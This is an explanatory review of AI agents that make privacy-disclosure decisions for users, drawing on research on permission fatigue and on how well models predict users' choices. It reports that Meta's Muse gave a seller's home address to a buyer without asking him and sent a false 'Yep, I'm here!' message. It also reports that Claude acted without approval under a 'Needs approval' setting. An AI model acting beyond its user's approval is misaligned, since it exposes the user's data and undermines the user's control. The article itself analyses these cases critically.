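# AI agents that make privacy decisions for their users, and the limits of what they learn

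## What a privacy proxy is and why people want one

A privacy proxy is an AI agent that decides for its user whether to disclose the user's data to a third party, which may be a website, an app, another person or another agent. It uses a large language model to make these decisions, learning what the user is willing to share and then answering most requests without asking the user. Proxies built only for this purpose are mostly research prototypes, but companies already sell general-purpose agents that disclose personal data while carrying out other tasks.

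*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes one such errand that went wrong in late September 2026. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched that month, deal with buyers. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, after the buyer arrived, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from Muse's own summary: the buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm, got the false message at 9:27, and left at 9:38 after nobody came down.

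Meta and Robb at first disagreed about the cause. David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that in similar past reports Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was outside. Grantham-Philips reports that Meta later gave Robb an explanation, which is consistent with both accounts. When he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, Robb had granted it "always allow" permissions, and he had put his pickup address into a template for replies to buyers. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. So Muse had permission, but Robb had never decided to give this buyer his address that evening.

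### Notice, consent and fatigue

The case for delegating privacy decisions starts from the failure of "notice and consent", in which a company publishes a privacy policy and the user agrees to it. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, collected more than 50,000 policies from 1996 to 2021 and found that the average length had grown to 4,191 words, which takes about 17 minutes to read. Reading the policy of every site one visits would take more than 400 hours a year. That total is rough because it assumes 1,462 different sites, a number Wagner took from a 2008 estimate, but no plausible correction would bring it down to an amount of time people would spend.

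Most people don't read privacy policies. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch in which 74% of users skipped the policy entirely, while the others spent less than 90 seconds on average on texts that take about half an hour to read. Plainer writing wouldn't help users who never open the policy. The consent dialogues that accompany the policies are often worse. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) argues that many of them use dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into accepting out of habit.

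Asking people to decide at the moment of disclosure can fail because those who face too many privacy questions stop weighing them, which researchers call privacy fatigue. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (Xu and Li, 2026) groups it with digital resignation, privacy cynicism and learned helplessness, all terms for feeling exposed and overwhelmed. Fatigue also leads to over-permissioning, in which users grant more access than the purpose requires. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) warn of this in commercial agents that rely on frequent prompts.

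The best measurement of the effect comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure proves little alone. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve or reject one plainly dangerous command per session. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no code or data of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic reviewer it had built, so the percentages may be different for somebody guarding a home address. Those caveats don't explain the decline over the session as easily. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people still read questions that look worth reading.

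Agents create more occasions to ask users for permission. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one high-level task can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents, with no person present. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that checks each action Muse suggests and allows it, blocks it, or sends it to the user for approval. Meta executives told Axios that constant approval requests can lead people to approve by reflex, so Muse lets previously authorized, lower-risk tasks go ahead without asking again. Standing permissions are a sensible way to reduce this fatigue, but Robb's address was disclosed through one.

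The evidence that people want an agent to make privacy decisions for them is mixed. Xu and Li showed 116 US participants storyboards of nine privacy agents. Participants were generally positive and said they trusted the accuracy of AI more than their own efforts. But their three favorite agents all dealt with data the user had already shared, for example by reviewing old disclosures whenever the user's preferences change. Participants were less accepting of agents that, like a privacy proxy, protect data before it is shared. They were also judging the agents from drawings in which the agent always worked.

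### One request from start to finish

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) uses a restaurant booking to show when an agent faces a privacy decision. The user tells the agent to book a table for Friday. The agent opens the restaurant's booking page, enters the date and the number of guests, and comes to a field that requires a phone number. The restaurant, which is the third party, has now requested data.

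Once the system has authenticated the request, the agent fetches from memory the phone number and whatever it holds about the user's wishes. The information about the user's wishes could be a privacy statement, which is a short description in the user's own words of what they are willing to share, or a set of prior decisions, each made up of an earlier request and the user's answer.

The agent then decides based on the user's past choices. If the user approved the same disclosure to another restaurant last month, the agent can treat that as a precedent and send the number. If the user has a history of refusing such requests, the agent withholds it, even if that might mean losing the table. If the history contains nothing comparable or is inconsistent, the agent passes the request to the user. This is called escalation, and a proxy that escalates every request just gives the user more prompts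 to answer.

Flemings and colleagues write the core of the problem as a function *A*(*D*, *R*). *R* is the incoming request, and *D* is the list of the user's past requests, each paired with the user's judgment of it. The function returns "appropriate" or "inappropriate", and the right output is the judgment that this particular user would have given. The agent escalates cases that *D* does not settle. The designer chooses whether the agent gets from *D* to an answer by a model's loose generalization or by logical inference from prior decisions. The setup also assumes that nobody has designed the request to manipulate the agent. That assumption is reasonable for requests from most restaurants, but less so for those from much of the web.

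Freiberger proposes a similar agent for consent banners. A new user would answer a few questions about motivation and privacy knowledge to give the agent a starting profile. The agent might automatically accept analytics cookies on news sites for an "Unconcerned" user, and would reject third-party tracking for a "Fundamentalist". It would escalate unclear or high-risk cases, and suggest a different site if even the minimum consent carried an unacceptable risk. Freiberger presents only a design, with no tested system, and leaves open how far European law would let an agent consent on a user's behalf.

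The idea is older than language models. In the early 2000s the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, recommended a format called the Platform for Privacy Preferences. Websites would publish their policies in machine-readable form, and a program on the user's side would compare them with the user's preferences. Participation was voluntary, and few websites took part. Wagner found that by 2021 only 0.3% of policies mentioned the format. Later "personal privacy assistants" predicted people's choices about phone permissions, often by grouping users with similar habits. According to Flemings and colleagues, assistants that relied on machine learning needed data from many users, and those that relied on hand-written rules did not transfer well between domains. Language models reduce both problems. They can read a request in ordinary English and generalize from a few of one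 person's decisions through in-context learning. This means that the decisions are given as examples in the prompt, and the model's weights do not change.

### Neighboring tools

Some privacy tools use language models to inform users but leave the decisions to them. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2026) presents PRISMe, a browser extension that rates the current site's privacy policy and answers questions about it in a chat. The 22 people who tried it valued the overviews and the chat. In the later proposal for a guardian agent, Freiberger says that explanatory tools mainly serve motivated users, which is a large part of the argument for tools that also make decisions.

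Xu and Li mention prompt redaction tools, which use a smaller language model to remove personal details from what a user types before the text goes to ChatGPT. If that model runs on the user's own device, it keeps those details from the company behind the chatbot. A privacy proxy instead controls what the agent sends to the restaurant. It can't always delete personal details, because the restaurant may need the number to hold the table.

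Permission settings are easier to confuse with a proxy. When Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. A setting like "Always allow" fixes the answer to a whole class of actions in advance and cannot distinguish one buyer from another, whereas a proxy is supposed to judge each request. Products already blur the two. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes went ahead without asking. When the researchers asked about an email draft it had created this way, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Conversely, Muse did a proxy's job by disclosing data to a stranger on its user's behalf, but it relied on a fixed setting to do so.

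### Contextual integrity, norms and preferences

Judging an individual request requires a way to describe it. Most researchers in this area use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. On this view, no piece of data is private or public in itself. A patient's diagnosis belongs in a conversation with their doctor but not in one with their employer. The theory describes a flow using five parameters, which apply equally well to the restaurant's request and Muse's disclosure.

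| Parameter | The restaurant's request | Muse's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Data type: what passes | Phone number | Home address |
| Data subject: whose data it is | The user | Robb |
| Sender | The agent, acting for the user | Muse, acting for Robb |
| Recipient | The restaurant | A Marketplace buyer |
| Transmission principle: the purpose or condition | To complete a reservation | To let the buyer collect a keyboard |

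A change to any row can change the verdict. If the agent sends the same phone number to the same restaurant for its marketing list, the transmission principle is different. If it books with a friend's number, the data subject is now someone who never delegated anything. In Robb's case the first four rows look ordinary, because people who sell things from home do give buyers their address. The problem is in the fifth row, because Robb expected the address to go out only after he had approved the sale, but he hadn't included that condition in his setup.

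His case also shows the difference between a privacy norm and a privacy preference. A norm is what people in general accept as an appropriate disclosure in a given context, while a preference is what one particular user accepts. Giving a restaurant a phone number satisfies the norm, but Flemings and colleagues note that a user who has been restrictive in the past might refuse. Michael and Roesner make the same point with a rule that blocks an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognized airlines. The rule is reasonable on average, but it doesn't suit a traveler who wants to book through a specialist agency, or one who never wants the passport shared at all. Researchers typically take norms from statutes or from surveys of many people's judgments, and neither source contains the wishes of the person whose data the agent holds. A proxy that follows only norms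 will therefore sometimes act against its own user's wishes, even when nearly everyone else would approve.

All of this calls for privacy literacy. In people, that means knowing how data is used and which disclosures are appropriate, and being able to act on that knowledge. People who have the knowledge don't always act on it. One of the user profiles Freiberger cites, the "Lazy Expert", still finds reviewing policies by hand too much trouble. General technical experience is not always enough either. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) mentions that Robb regularly reviews consumer technology, yet he misjudged what "always allow" covered.

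Privacy literacy is used here as a working term for two abilities of a language model, and it implies nothing about what the model understands. The first is the ability to tell which disclosures people would accept. The second is the ability to disclose accordingly when the model has the data in memory, a task to finish and a third party waiting for an answer. A model can have the first ability without the second, much as the Lazy Expert does.

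## What counts as a correct decision

Whether a proxy was right to disclose something depends on the standard, and researchers use at least four. Under the simplest, which Flemings and colleagues use, a proxy decides correctly when it does what the user would have done. Under a more demanding standard, the proxy has to make the choice the user would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on how preferences change while people use AI, defines "reflective endorsement" as how much a person still supports an outcome when judging it by their later preferences.

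Researchers can also measure the privacy norm by the answer most people give to the same request, regardless of what the individual user would choose. Or they can write an expert baseline, which sets the right answer in advance by a rule such as "refuse data that the task doesn't need".

People who describe privacy assistants often treat users' preferences and their best interests as a single standard. In *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025) describe assistants whose decisions align with users' "true preferences and best interests". But people sometimes prefer what is bad for them, and then an assistant can't serve both.

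*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) includes a request for which the standards lead to different answers. An Airbnb user starts a search for accommodation for a trip in three months, and the app asks for the phone's location. The researchers' baseline answer is to deny, presumably because the user's current location is irrelevant to a trip that far off. About 70% of the 147 participants who decided on this request allowed it.

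| Standard | Who supplies the answer | Answer to Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own choice | The user, on seeing the request | Allow for about 70% of participants, deny for the rest |
| The choice endorsed after reflection | The same user, after weighing the reasons | Unknown, though some who allowed it might change their minds |
| The majority's choice | Most of the people asked | Allow |
| The expert baseline | Researchers applying a fixed rule | Deny |

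Language models also disagreed on the request. With no information about the user, OpenAI's GPT-4o denied it and Mistral Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, allowed it once. Given each participant's privacy statement, GPT-4o still denied the request for 88% of participants, and so matched only a third of their actual choices. Mistral Medium 3 denied it for 11% and matched 70%. GPT-4o therefore does much better than Mistral Medium 3 on this request when judged by the expert baseline, but much worse when judged by the user's own choice.

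### The app-permission study

Groschupp and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Huawei's Swiss subsidiary, ran the fullest comparison of these standards so far. They chose smartphone permissions because people have already handled many of them. The 307 participants, from the US and the UK, first wrote a privacy statement, which took a median of about eight minutes. They then answered requests from 14 popular Android apps for access to their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. This produced 14,682 decisions on 111 different requests.

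Most of the requests (84) named only the app and the permission. The other 27 came with a short scenario, and the researchers sorted these by how reasonable they were. Six were essential because the user had started something that required the permission, such as a video call, which needs the camera. The baseline answer to these is to allow. In another six, like Airbnb's, the permission had no apparent benefit or was unrelated to what the user was doing or to the app's purpose. The researchers call these "sensitive", though "unneeded" is clearer, and the baseline answer is to deny. The remaining 15 were discretionary and have no baseline answer. In one of them, the dating app Tinder asks for the user's contacts so it can hide the user's profile from people they know.

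Six generic models, which had no information about the user, answered the same requests. GPT-4.1 matched the majority of participants most often, on 86% of requests, and the other models matched it on 75% to 85%. All six models allowed every essential request. The majority is a poor guide on the six unneeded requests, because most participants allowed two of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all six of these requests, so they scored six out of six against the baseline but only four out of six against the majority.

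Agreement with individuals was lower. The researchers tested generic and personalized versions of GPT-4o and Mistral. The personalized versions had the participant's privacy statement in the prompt.

| Type of request | Participants who denied | GPT-4o, generic | GPT-4o, personalized | Mistral, generic | Mistral, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App and permission only | 60% | 67.8% | 71.0% | 66.3% | 69.8% |
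| Discretionary | 54% | 57.0% | 65.9% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Essential | 8% | 92.2% | 91.4% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| Unneeded | 55% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| All | 56% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |

*The last four columns give agreement with the individual participant's own decision.*

A generic model gives everyone the same answer, which caps how often it can agree with users. If a share *p* of users would allow a request, no single answer can agree with more than the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. On essential requests, where participants denied 8%, the cap is 92%, and both generic models reached it. People are much more divided on discretionary requests, and only four of the 15 had a consensus above 75%. A privacy statement should help most there, and for GPT-4o it raised agreement by nine points, compared with only four over all requests.

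Results varied widely around that average, with agreement rising by as much as 55 points for some users and falling by as much as 33 for others. Groschupp and colleagues found that those who gained most had usually stated a simple, strong rule and followed it, such as granting apps whatever they ask for. Those whose agreement fell had either written a strong statement and then acted against it, or written a balanced statement and made mixed decisions. Longer statements were associated with slightly better agreement (a correlation of 0.18). Neither the format (a form or a chatbot) nor the topic of the questions (phones or data sharing in general) made a significant difference.

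The researchers also tried adding eight of each user's decisions to the prompt. Agreement fell by about 1%, while wrong grants fell by 5% and wrong denials rose by 7%. The examples therefore made the model more cautious but no better at matching its user's decisions.

All these models are now more than a year old, and the researchers personalized only two of them. Current models would probably avoid some of the obvious errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed 18 actions proposed by a simulated assistant. It flagged all seven that went beyond the user's task, but also flagged three that the task required. A better model still can't raise the cap on generic answers, because that cap comes from people disagreeing with each other. Nor can it settle what to do when what a user writes differs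 from what they do.

### What a majority leaves out

The 86% figure would mean more if the majority were a reliable guide to what is appropriate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had 677 people rate how private various texts were. Overall agreement was only 0.39, where 1 is complete agreement, and it was lowest among participants with doctorates, at 0.22.

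A majority can also differ systematically from experts. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of privacy in agents' responses, compares the majority label of paid annotators with labels its authors had checked themselves. Agreement beyond chance was 0.62 on whether a response leaked something and 0.39 on whether it left out something it should have included. If that pattern holds for proxies, a majority standard will be better at detecting oversharing than excessive withholding.

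*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025), which takes the majority view of five PhD-level raters as its ground truth, suggests that when human opinions are diverse, the best action for a model may be no action. This only partly solves the problem for an agent acting as a user's proxy, because a third party is waiting for an answer and doing nothing amounts to a denial.

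### The trade-off with over-permissioning

The user's own choice is a natural but imperfect standard for judging a proxy. Participants in the permission study denied only 55% of the unneeded requests, so a proxy that copied every choice would have scored 100% for agreement while granting the other 45%. Groschupp and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the apps because they were well known.

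People behaved similarly when they imagined training an AI agent. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 Americans which data a future personal assistant could share with various tools. Some requests included data that the tool did not need, and 97% of participants agreed to share such data at least once, even though they had answered questions about their privacy concerns beforehand and saw a warning with every request.

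Wu and colleagues also asked participants which data they thought each task needed, and the answers help explain the mistakes. Participants shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they knew it wasn't. Misjudging what a task needs therefore seems to account for much of the over-permissioning, but some people knowingly share data the task doesn't require. Participants were careful with some data, though, and withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of the cases where a task needed one.

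In the permission study, GPT-4o granted 16.5% of unneeded requests as a generic model and 13.5% once personalized with the privacy statements, while Mistral's share rose from 15.0% to 24.3%. The share of unneeded requests that Mistral granted but the participant had personally refused doubled, from 4.4% to 8.8%.

This is partly an expected trade-off, because some users say they are permissive and a faithful model acts on what they say. But the trade-off can't explain all of it. By the reported rates, nearly half of Mistral's additional unsafe grants contradicted both the user's decision and the baseline, so they were wrong by both standards. The most likely cause is that some users' statements sounded more permissive than their decisions were. Even so, the personalized Mistral granted far fewer unneeded requests than the participants did.

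### Stated preferences and behavior

When a user's statement and decisions conflict, a proxy has to know which of them counts as the user's own choice. Researchers call the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behavior the privacy paradox. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, recounts an experiment in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card.

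Some scholars deny that there is a paradox. Daniel Solove, a legal scholar whom Cofone discusses, argues that the experiments wrongly equate a general attitude with a decision in a particular context. Somebody can care a lot about privacy and still see no harm in one shop knowing their address. If he is right, even a sincere statement such as "I am very concerned about my privacy" gives a proxy little help with Airbnb's request.

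In Cofone's explanation, people disclose their data while still valuing privacy because they don't know what will happen to the data and so can't give the risk its proper weight. The rival explanation is that they know what they want but give in to the temptation of an immediate reward. A user who gives in to temptation might want the proxy to hold them to what they said, while an uncertain user needs information and a way to change the decision later.

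To separate the explanations, Cofone offered 357 Americans a choice of Starbucks vouchers. They could have $7 if a promotional website published their name and favorite drink, or $5 if it did not. They could choose immediately, or wait a week and choose after learning more about the website. Someone who expects to be tempted should pay to lock in the $5 voucher, while someone uncertain should pay to keep the choice open.

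When waiting cost a dollar, 14% of participants still waited, and 10% still locked in the private voucher when choosing immediately cost a dollar. Charging for an immediate choice also raised the share who waited to 61%, from 22% when neither option carried a charge. Cofone concludes that people mainly want flexibility, which fits uncertainty better than temptation. The evidence for this is modest, because a charge for choosing early gives even someone who cares only about money a reason to wait, and the difference between 14% and 10% is small for groups of about 120 people.

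### Reflection or persuasion

If uncertainty explains much of what people disclose, asking them again with better information should bring a proxy closer to what they want. Groschupp and colleagues tried this. While participants were deciding, a personalized model decided on the same requests. The researchers then showed each participant up to eight of the model's decisions, with its reasons, and asked whether they agreed. They collected feedback on 1,298 model decisions about requests that participants had also decided on themselves.

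In 611 of these, the participant and the model disagreed about whether to allow the request. Participants sided with the model in 49% of these disagreements, kept their own view in 42%, and were unsure in the rest. Those who had first allowed a request accepted the model's denial 60% of the time, but those who had first denied a request accepted the model's approval only 27% of the time.

About half of the model's apparent errors may have been improvements, or participants may have been agreeing with a well-written argument, since they saw the model's explanation before they answered. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of explanations on questions with known answers. With GPT-4o's help, 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain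 amount. They followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation, whether the prediction was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not improve. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies with the same pattern.

The personalized models in the permission study were also given the participant's privacy statement before generating their reasons, which was another advantage. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser gave people the same recommendation and evidence, with or without arguments tailored to their circumstances. Tailoring raised the share who reconsidered their decision from 35% to 59% but made no detectable difference to how people rated the adviser. A user persuaded this way may not notice anything unusual.

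Explanations do sometimes help people think. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations raised people's confidence on visual puzzles without raising their accuracy, but improved accuracy on verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test. On the logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right. People who saw explanations also corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer.

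A permission request is closer to a verbal problem than to a visual puzzle, which is some reason to rely on the feedback results. But unlike a logic question, a permission request may not include everything needed to check the answer. Users can check the model's claim that an app doesn't need their location against common sense, but they mostly have to trust its claim that the app will handle the data responsibly.

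The gap between 60% and 27% is the best evidence that participants weren't simply deferring to the model, since pure deference would have moved people about equally in both directions. Perhaps the reasons for denying were better, or perhaps denying felt like the respectable answer, although the researchers had avoided words like "privacy" in the questions that led to the statements. Participants had also committed to their own answers first, which makes deference less likely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that the longer people spent forming their own opinion, the less likely the AI was to change it. But the permission study gave each participant 52 requests in about half an hour, which left little time to form opinions.

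A cleaner test would give some participants an equally fluent argument for the opposite decision. If people endorse whichever argument they read, the feedback measures persuasion. Researchers could also ask again a few weeks later without showing the explanation, which would be closer to the definition in *Constructive Alignment*.

Until someone runs such a test, the study's headline success rate of 79% to 99% should be interpreted cautiously. Groschupp and colleagues calculate this adjusted score as *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*, where *a* is the share of decisions on which the model and user agreed and *c* is the share of disagreements in which other evidence favored the model. For requests without a scenario, the personalized GPT-4o agreed with users 71.0% of the time and was favored in 54.9% of the disagreements for which there was feedback, which gives 86.9%.

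This formula can only raise the agreement rate, and it never subtracts cases where the model and the user make the same mistake. On unneeded requests, the personalized GPT-4o has an adjusted score of 93.5% when the baseline is used to resolve disagreements, but it denied only 86.5% of those requests. The seven-point difference comes from requests that both the model and the user granted, which the formula counts as successes.

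### Obeying the user or protecting them

The argument for obeying the user starts from the fact that the data is theirs. An expert baseline shows what a task needs, but people are entitled to share more than that, and often have reasons to. In Yan's study, participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of errands and travel. One of the assistant's seven excess actions was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 participants who approved or denied every action themselves, 30 approved the call. By the study's definition the call was overreach, but most of these participants seem to have found it helpful. A baseline also counts every unneeded disclosure as an equal error. In Wu and colleagues' study, people overshared the name of their online workspace 89% of the time, although sharing it seems unlikely to do much harm.

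People who favor protecting the user can argue that a choice made without the relevant facts is weak evidence of what a person wants. The data supports this for people who wrongly thought the information was necessary, who shared it 78% of the time. But people who knew it was unnecessary still shared it 38% of the time, and an agent that overrules them replaces their judgment with its designer's.

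Privacy fatigue is another argument for protection. A proxy that learns from tired, inattentive decisions will repeat them faster and without the user's occasional second thoughts. Having users approve each disclosure manually is also a weak safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the seven excess actions in Yan's study, but participants who received its warnings still approved 46% of the requests for those actions, including 41% of the requests to read their recent bank transactions.

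A protective proxy also causes problems for users when it denies something they needed. The eight added examples in the permission study reduced wrong grants but increased wrong denials by more. Someone must also write the proxy's baseline, and Groschupp and colleagues could do so for only 12 of their 27 scenarios, which leaves the other 15 without an expert answer.

The researchers also assume that nobody is trying to deceive the model. The apps could ask for more than they needed, but they did not hide instructions in their requests or put false claims in their descriptions. Even without such deception, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each denied only three of the six unneeded requests, and the researchers suspect that plausible-sounding incentives swayed some models. If a requester can influence what the user or the model believes, the user's choice in the moment becomes a less reliable standard,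 and a rule set in advance becomes more attractive.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if a proxy treats grants and denials differently. A user can usually reverse a denial by sharing the data later, but can't take back a home address once a stranger has read it. The feedback also supports treating them differently, since participants often welcomed a model that was stricter than they had been and seldom welcomed one that was more lenient. A proxy could therefore treat its user's denials as binding and their past grants as open to question, particularly where the third party has no evident need for the data. This would still frustrate users who share freely by choice, so they would need a way to tell the proxy to stop questioning their grants.

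## Learning from a user's past choices

An agent that is supposed to decide as its user would has to predict choices the user hasn't made yet. People often act against what they say about privacy, so their past decisions seem like better evidence than their stated preferences. Researchers were making these predictions years before language models could help, mostly for smartphone permissions, where the same few questions come up constantly.

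### Profiles and classifiers

Early assistants sorted people into types. *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) reported on 72 people who tried a personalized privacy assistant on their own Android phones. The assistant asked each person a few questions, matched them to a profile of people with similar preferences, and recommended permission settings. Participants adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. The researchers then sent daily reminders to review the settings, and participants changed only 5.1% of the ones they had adopted.

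However, a setting stays the same whatever the app is doing. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tried to predict each decision separately. They modified the Android phones of 131 people for about a month each. Apps on these phones made a sensitive request roughly every six seconds. Once a day, the phone described a request that an app had just made and asked whether the participant would have allowed it. Participants said they would have denied 60% of these requests.

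Android's newest rule at the time was to ask the user the first time an app requested a permission, then apply that answer to every later request. The researchers estimated that this rule would have matched participants' wishes 84% of the time. They trained a classifier, a statistical model that sorts cases into categories, on the circumstances of each request and how often the participant had denied similar ones. It prompted the participant when its prediction was uncertain, and predicted 96.8% of decisions correctly.

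That average combines two different groups. Just over half of participants (53%) allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything. The rest took account of circumstances, such as whether the app was open on the screen. One version of the classifier had a median accuracy of 99% for people who nearly always gave the same answer, but only 75% for people who weighed the circumstances. Without the record of past denials, accuracy for this second group was 69%. Data on their phone habits, such as how they locked the screen, made almost no difference.

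These systems also depended on a short, fixed list of permissions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu and colleagues note that notable earlier assistants for smart devices covered only 15 data types, and that a conventional classifier must be retrained to handle a new one. An agent that books flights, files taxes and messages friends will often encounter new data types.

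### Borrowing from people with similar habits

A language model can judge a request for an unfamiliar data type from its description. Wu and colleagues used this ability in a permission assistant that draws on the user's own history and on the choices of similar people. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. The imagined requests covered 142 data types in eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance. The researchers then trained and tested the real assistant on the answers of 181 participants, excluding those who gave a lasting "always" or "never" on fewer than five tasks.

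The answers gave some reason to think prediction would work. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or denied everything in entertainment tasks, and a similar share did so in smart-home tasks. Only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel. There were also similarities between participants. Among pairs who had answered the same requests, 70% had similar preferences on at least 60% of the data types.

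The assistant's first component uses in-context learning. OpenAI's o3-mini receives a description of the user (age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy) and a list of the user's past decisions. Each entry gives the task, the data type, the tool that requested the data and the user's answer. The model then predicts the user's answer to a new request and outputs a confidence level for the prediction.

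The second component is collaborative filtering, a technique used in many film and shopping recommendations. It uses a large table with a row for each user and a column for each request, in which most cells are empty because nobody answers every request. The method represents each user and each request as a list of numbers, and adjusts these so that users who gave similar answers have similar numbers. To fill an empty cell, it multiplies the user's numbers by the request's numbers and adds up the results, with a high total predicting approval. The method needs no description of the data, but it can't make predictions for a request that no one has answered before.

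The researchers combined the two by adding the collaborative filter's most confident predictions, which covered 35% of requests, to the language model's prompt as further examples. Adding all of the filter's predictions made the results worse. The table shows how the combined assistant improved with more history.

| Past tasks in the user's history | Accuracy | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful denials |
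|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

*Wrongful approvals are a share of the requests the participant refused, and wrongful denials are a share of those the participant approved.*

Giving the agent one to four of a user's past tasks raised accuracy by 10.8 points, and adding more helped much less. A task usually involves several pieces of data, so even a short history contains more decisions than tasks. The short history reduced wrongful denials by 13 points but wrongful approvals, which expose data, by only five. Wrongful approvals kept declining slowly as the history grew.

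The model's starting score of 66.9% is lower than the 69.3% that a program would have scored by approving everything, since participants had approved 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test. Such a program would be a poor proxy because it would also approve every request that participants refused, but the comparison shows how little the model could infer from demographics and attitudes alone.

Combining the language model with the collaborative filter didn't add much either. Alone, the language model scored 84.4% and the filter scored 83.3%. The combined assistant's rate of wrongful approvals was 2.7 points lower than the language model's, but the rates varied by about two points between test runs.

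Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy on high-confidence predictions, but these cover only 25.9% of the requests. An assistant that acted only on these would have to ask the user about the other three quarters. Collaborative filtering without a language model did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests. The filter could make a prediction for every request in the test, so other participants must already have answered them all. The test therefore provides little evidence about unfamiliar data types, which were a main reason for using a language model.

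The researchers also left out the answers that would have been hardest to use. In more than half of their answers, participants gave a yes or no that applied only once, after which the assistant should ask again. The test counted only the "always share" and "never share" answers, which made up about 44% of the total, so the 85.1% describes cases where people already had a firm rule in mind.

As with the phone classifier, accuracy varied a lot between users. It averaged 97.6% for the most predictable fifth of participants and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. For one participant it was 49%. This person was generally willing to share smart-home, travel and health data but tended to refuse requests for social, finance and shopping data. The model apparently applied the pattern from one set of areas to the other. The model was also too cautious with some kinds of data. When participants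 had agreed to share their payment details, it wrongly refused 87.5% of the time.

### How ARIEL reasons from precedent

Flemings and colleagues object to letting a language model make the decision in this way. The model may misread the user's history, and the user can't check which past decisions it relied on, because a model's explanation often doesn't match how it reached its answer. They propose ARIEL (Agentic Reasoning with Individualized Entailment Logic) instead, in which a language model interprets and ranks the parts of a request and fixed rules then produce the verdict. They say one decision entails another if anyone who made the first would have to make the second.

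Before any request arrives, a language model reads the user's past decisions and ranks the possible values of four of the five contextual integrity parameters. The fifth, the data subject, is always the user. The model ranks data types by sensitivity, recipients by how much the user trusts them and what authority they have, and senders by their authority to pass the data on. It ranks transmission principles by the strength of their safeguards and the relevance of their purpose. In each ranking, level 1 is the least risky.

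Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sorted data types into six levels for one user, from public information at level 1 to medical data at level 6. In between, in order, were preferences and habits, information about the home, contact information and social connections, and sensitive personal and location information. The model bases such rankings on the user's own decisions where it can. If a user agrees to share something with their parents but refuses to share it with friends, the model ranks parents as more trusted. Where the user's decisions don't settle the order, the model defaults to what is typical of most people.

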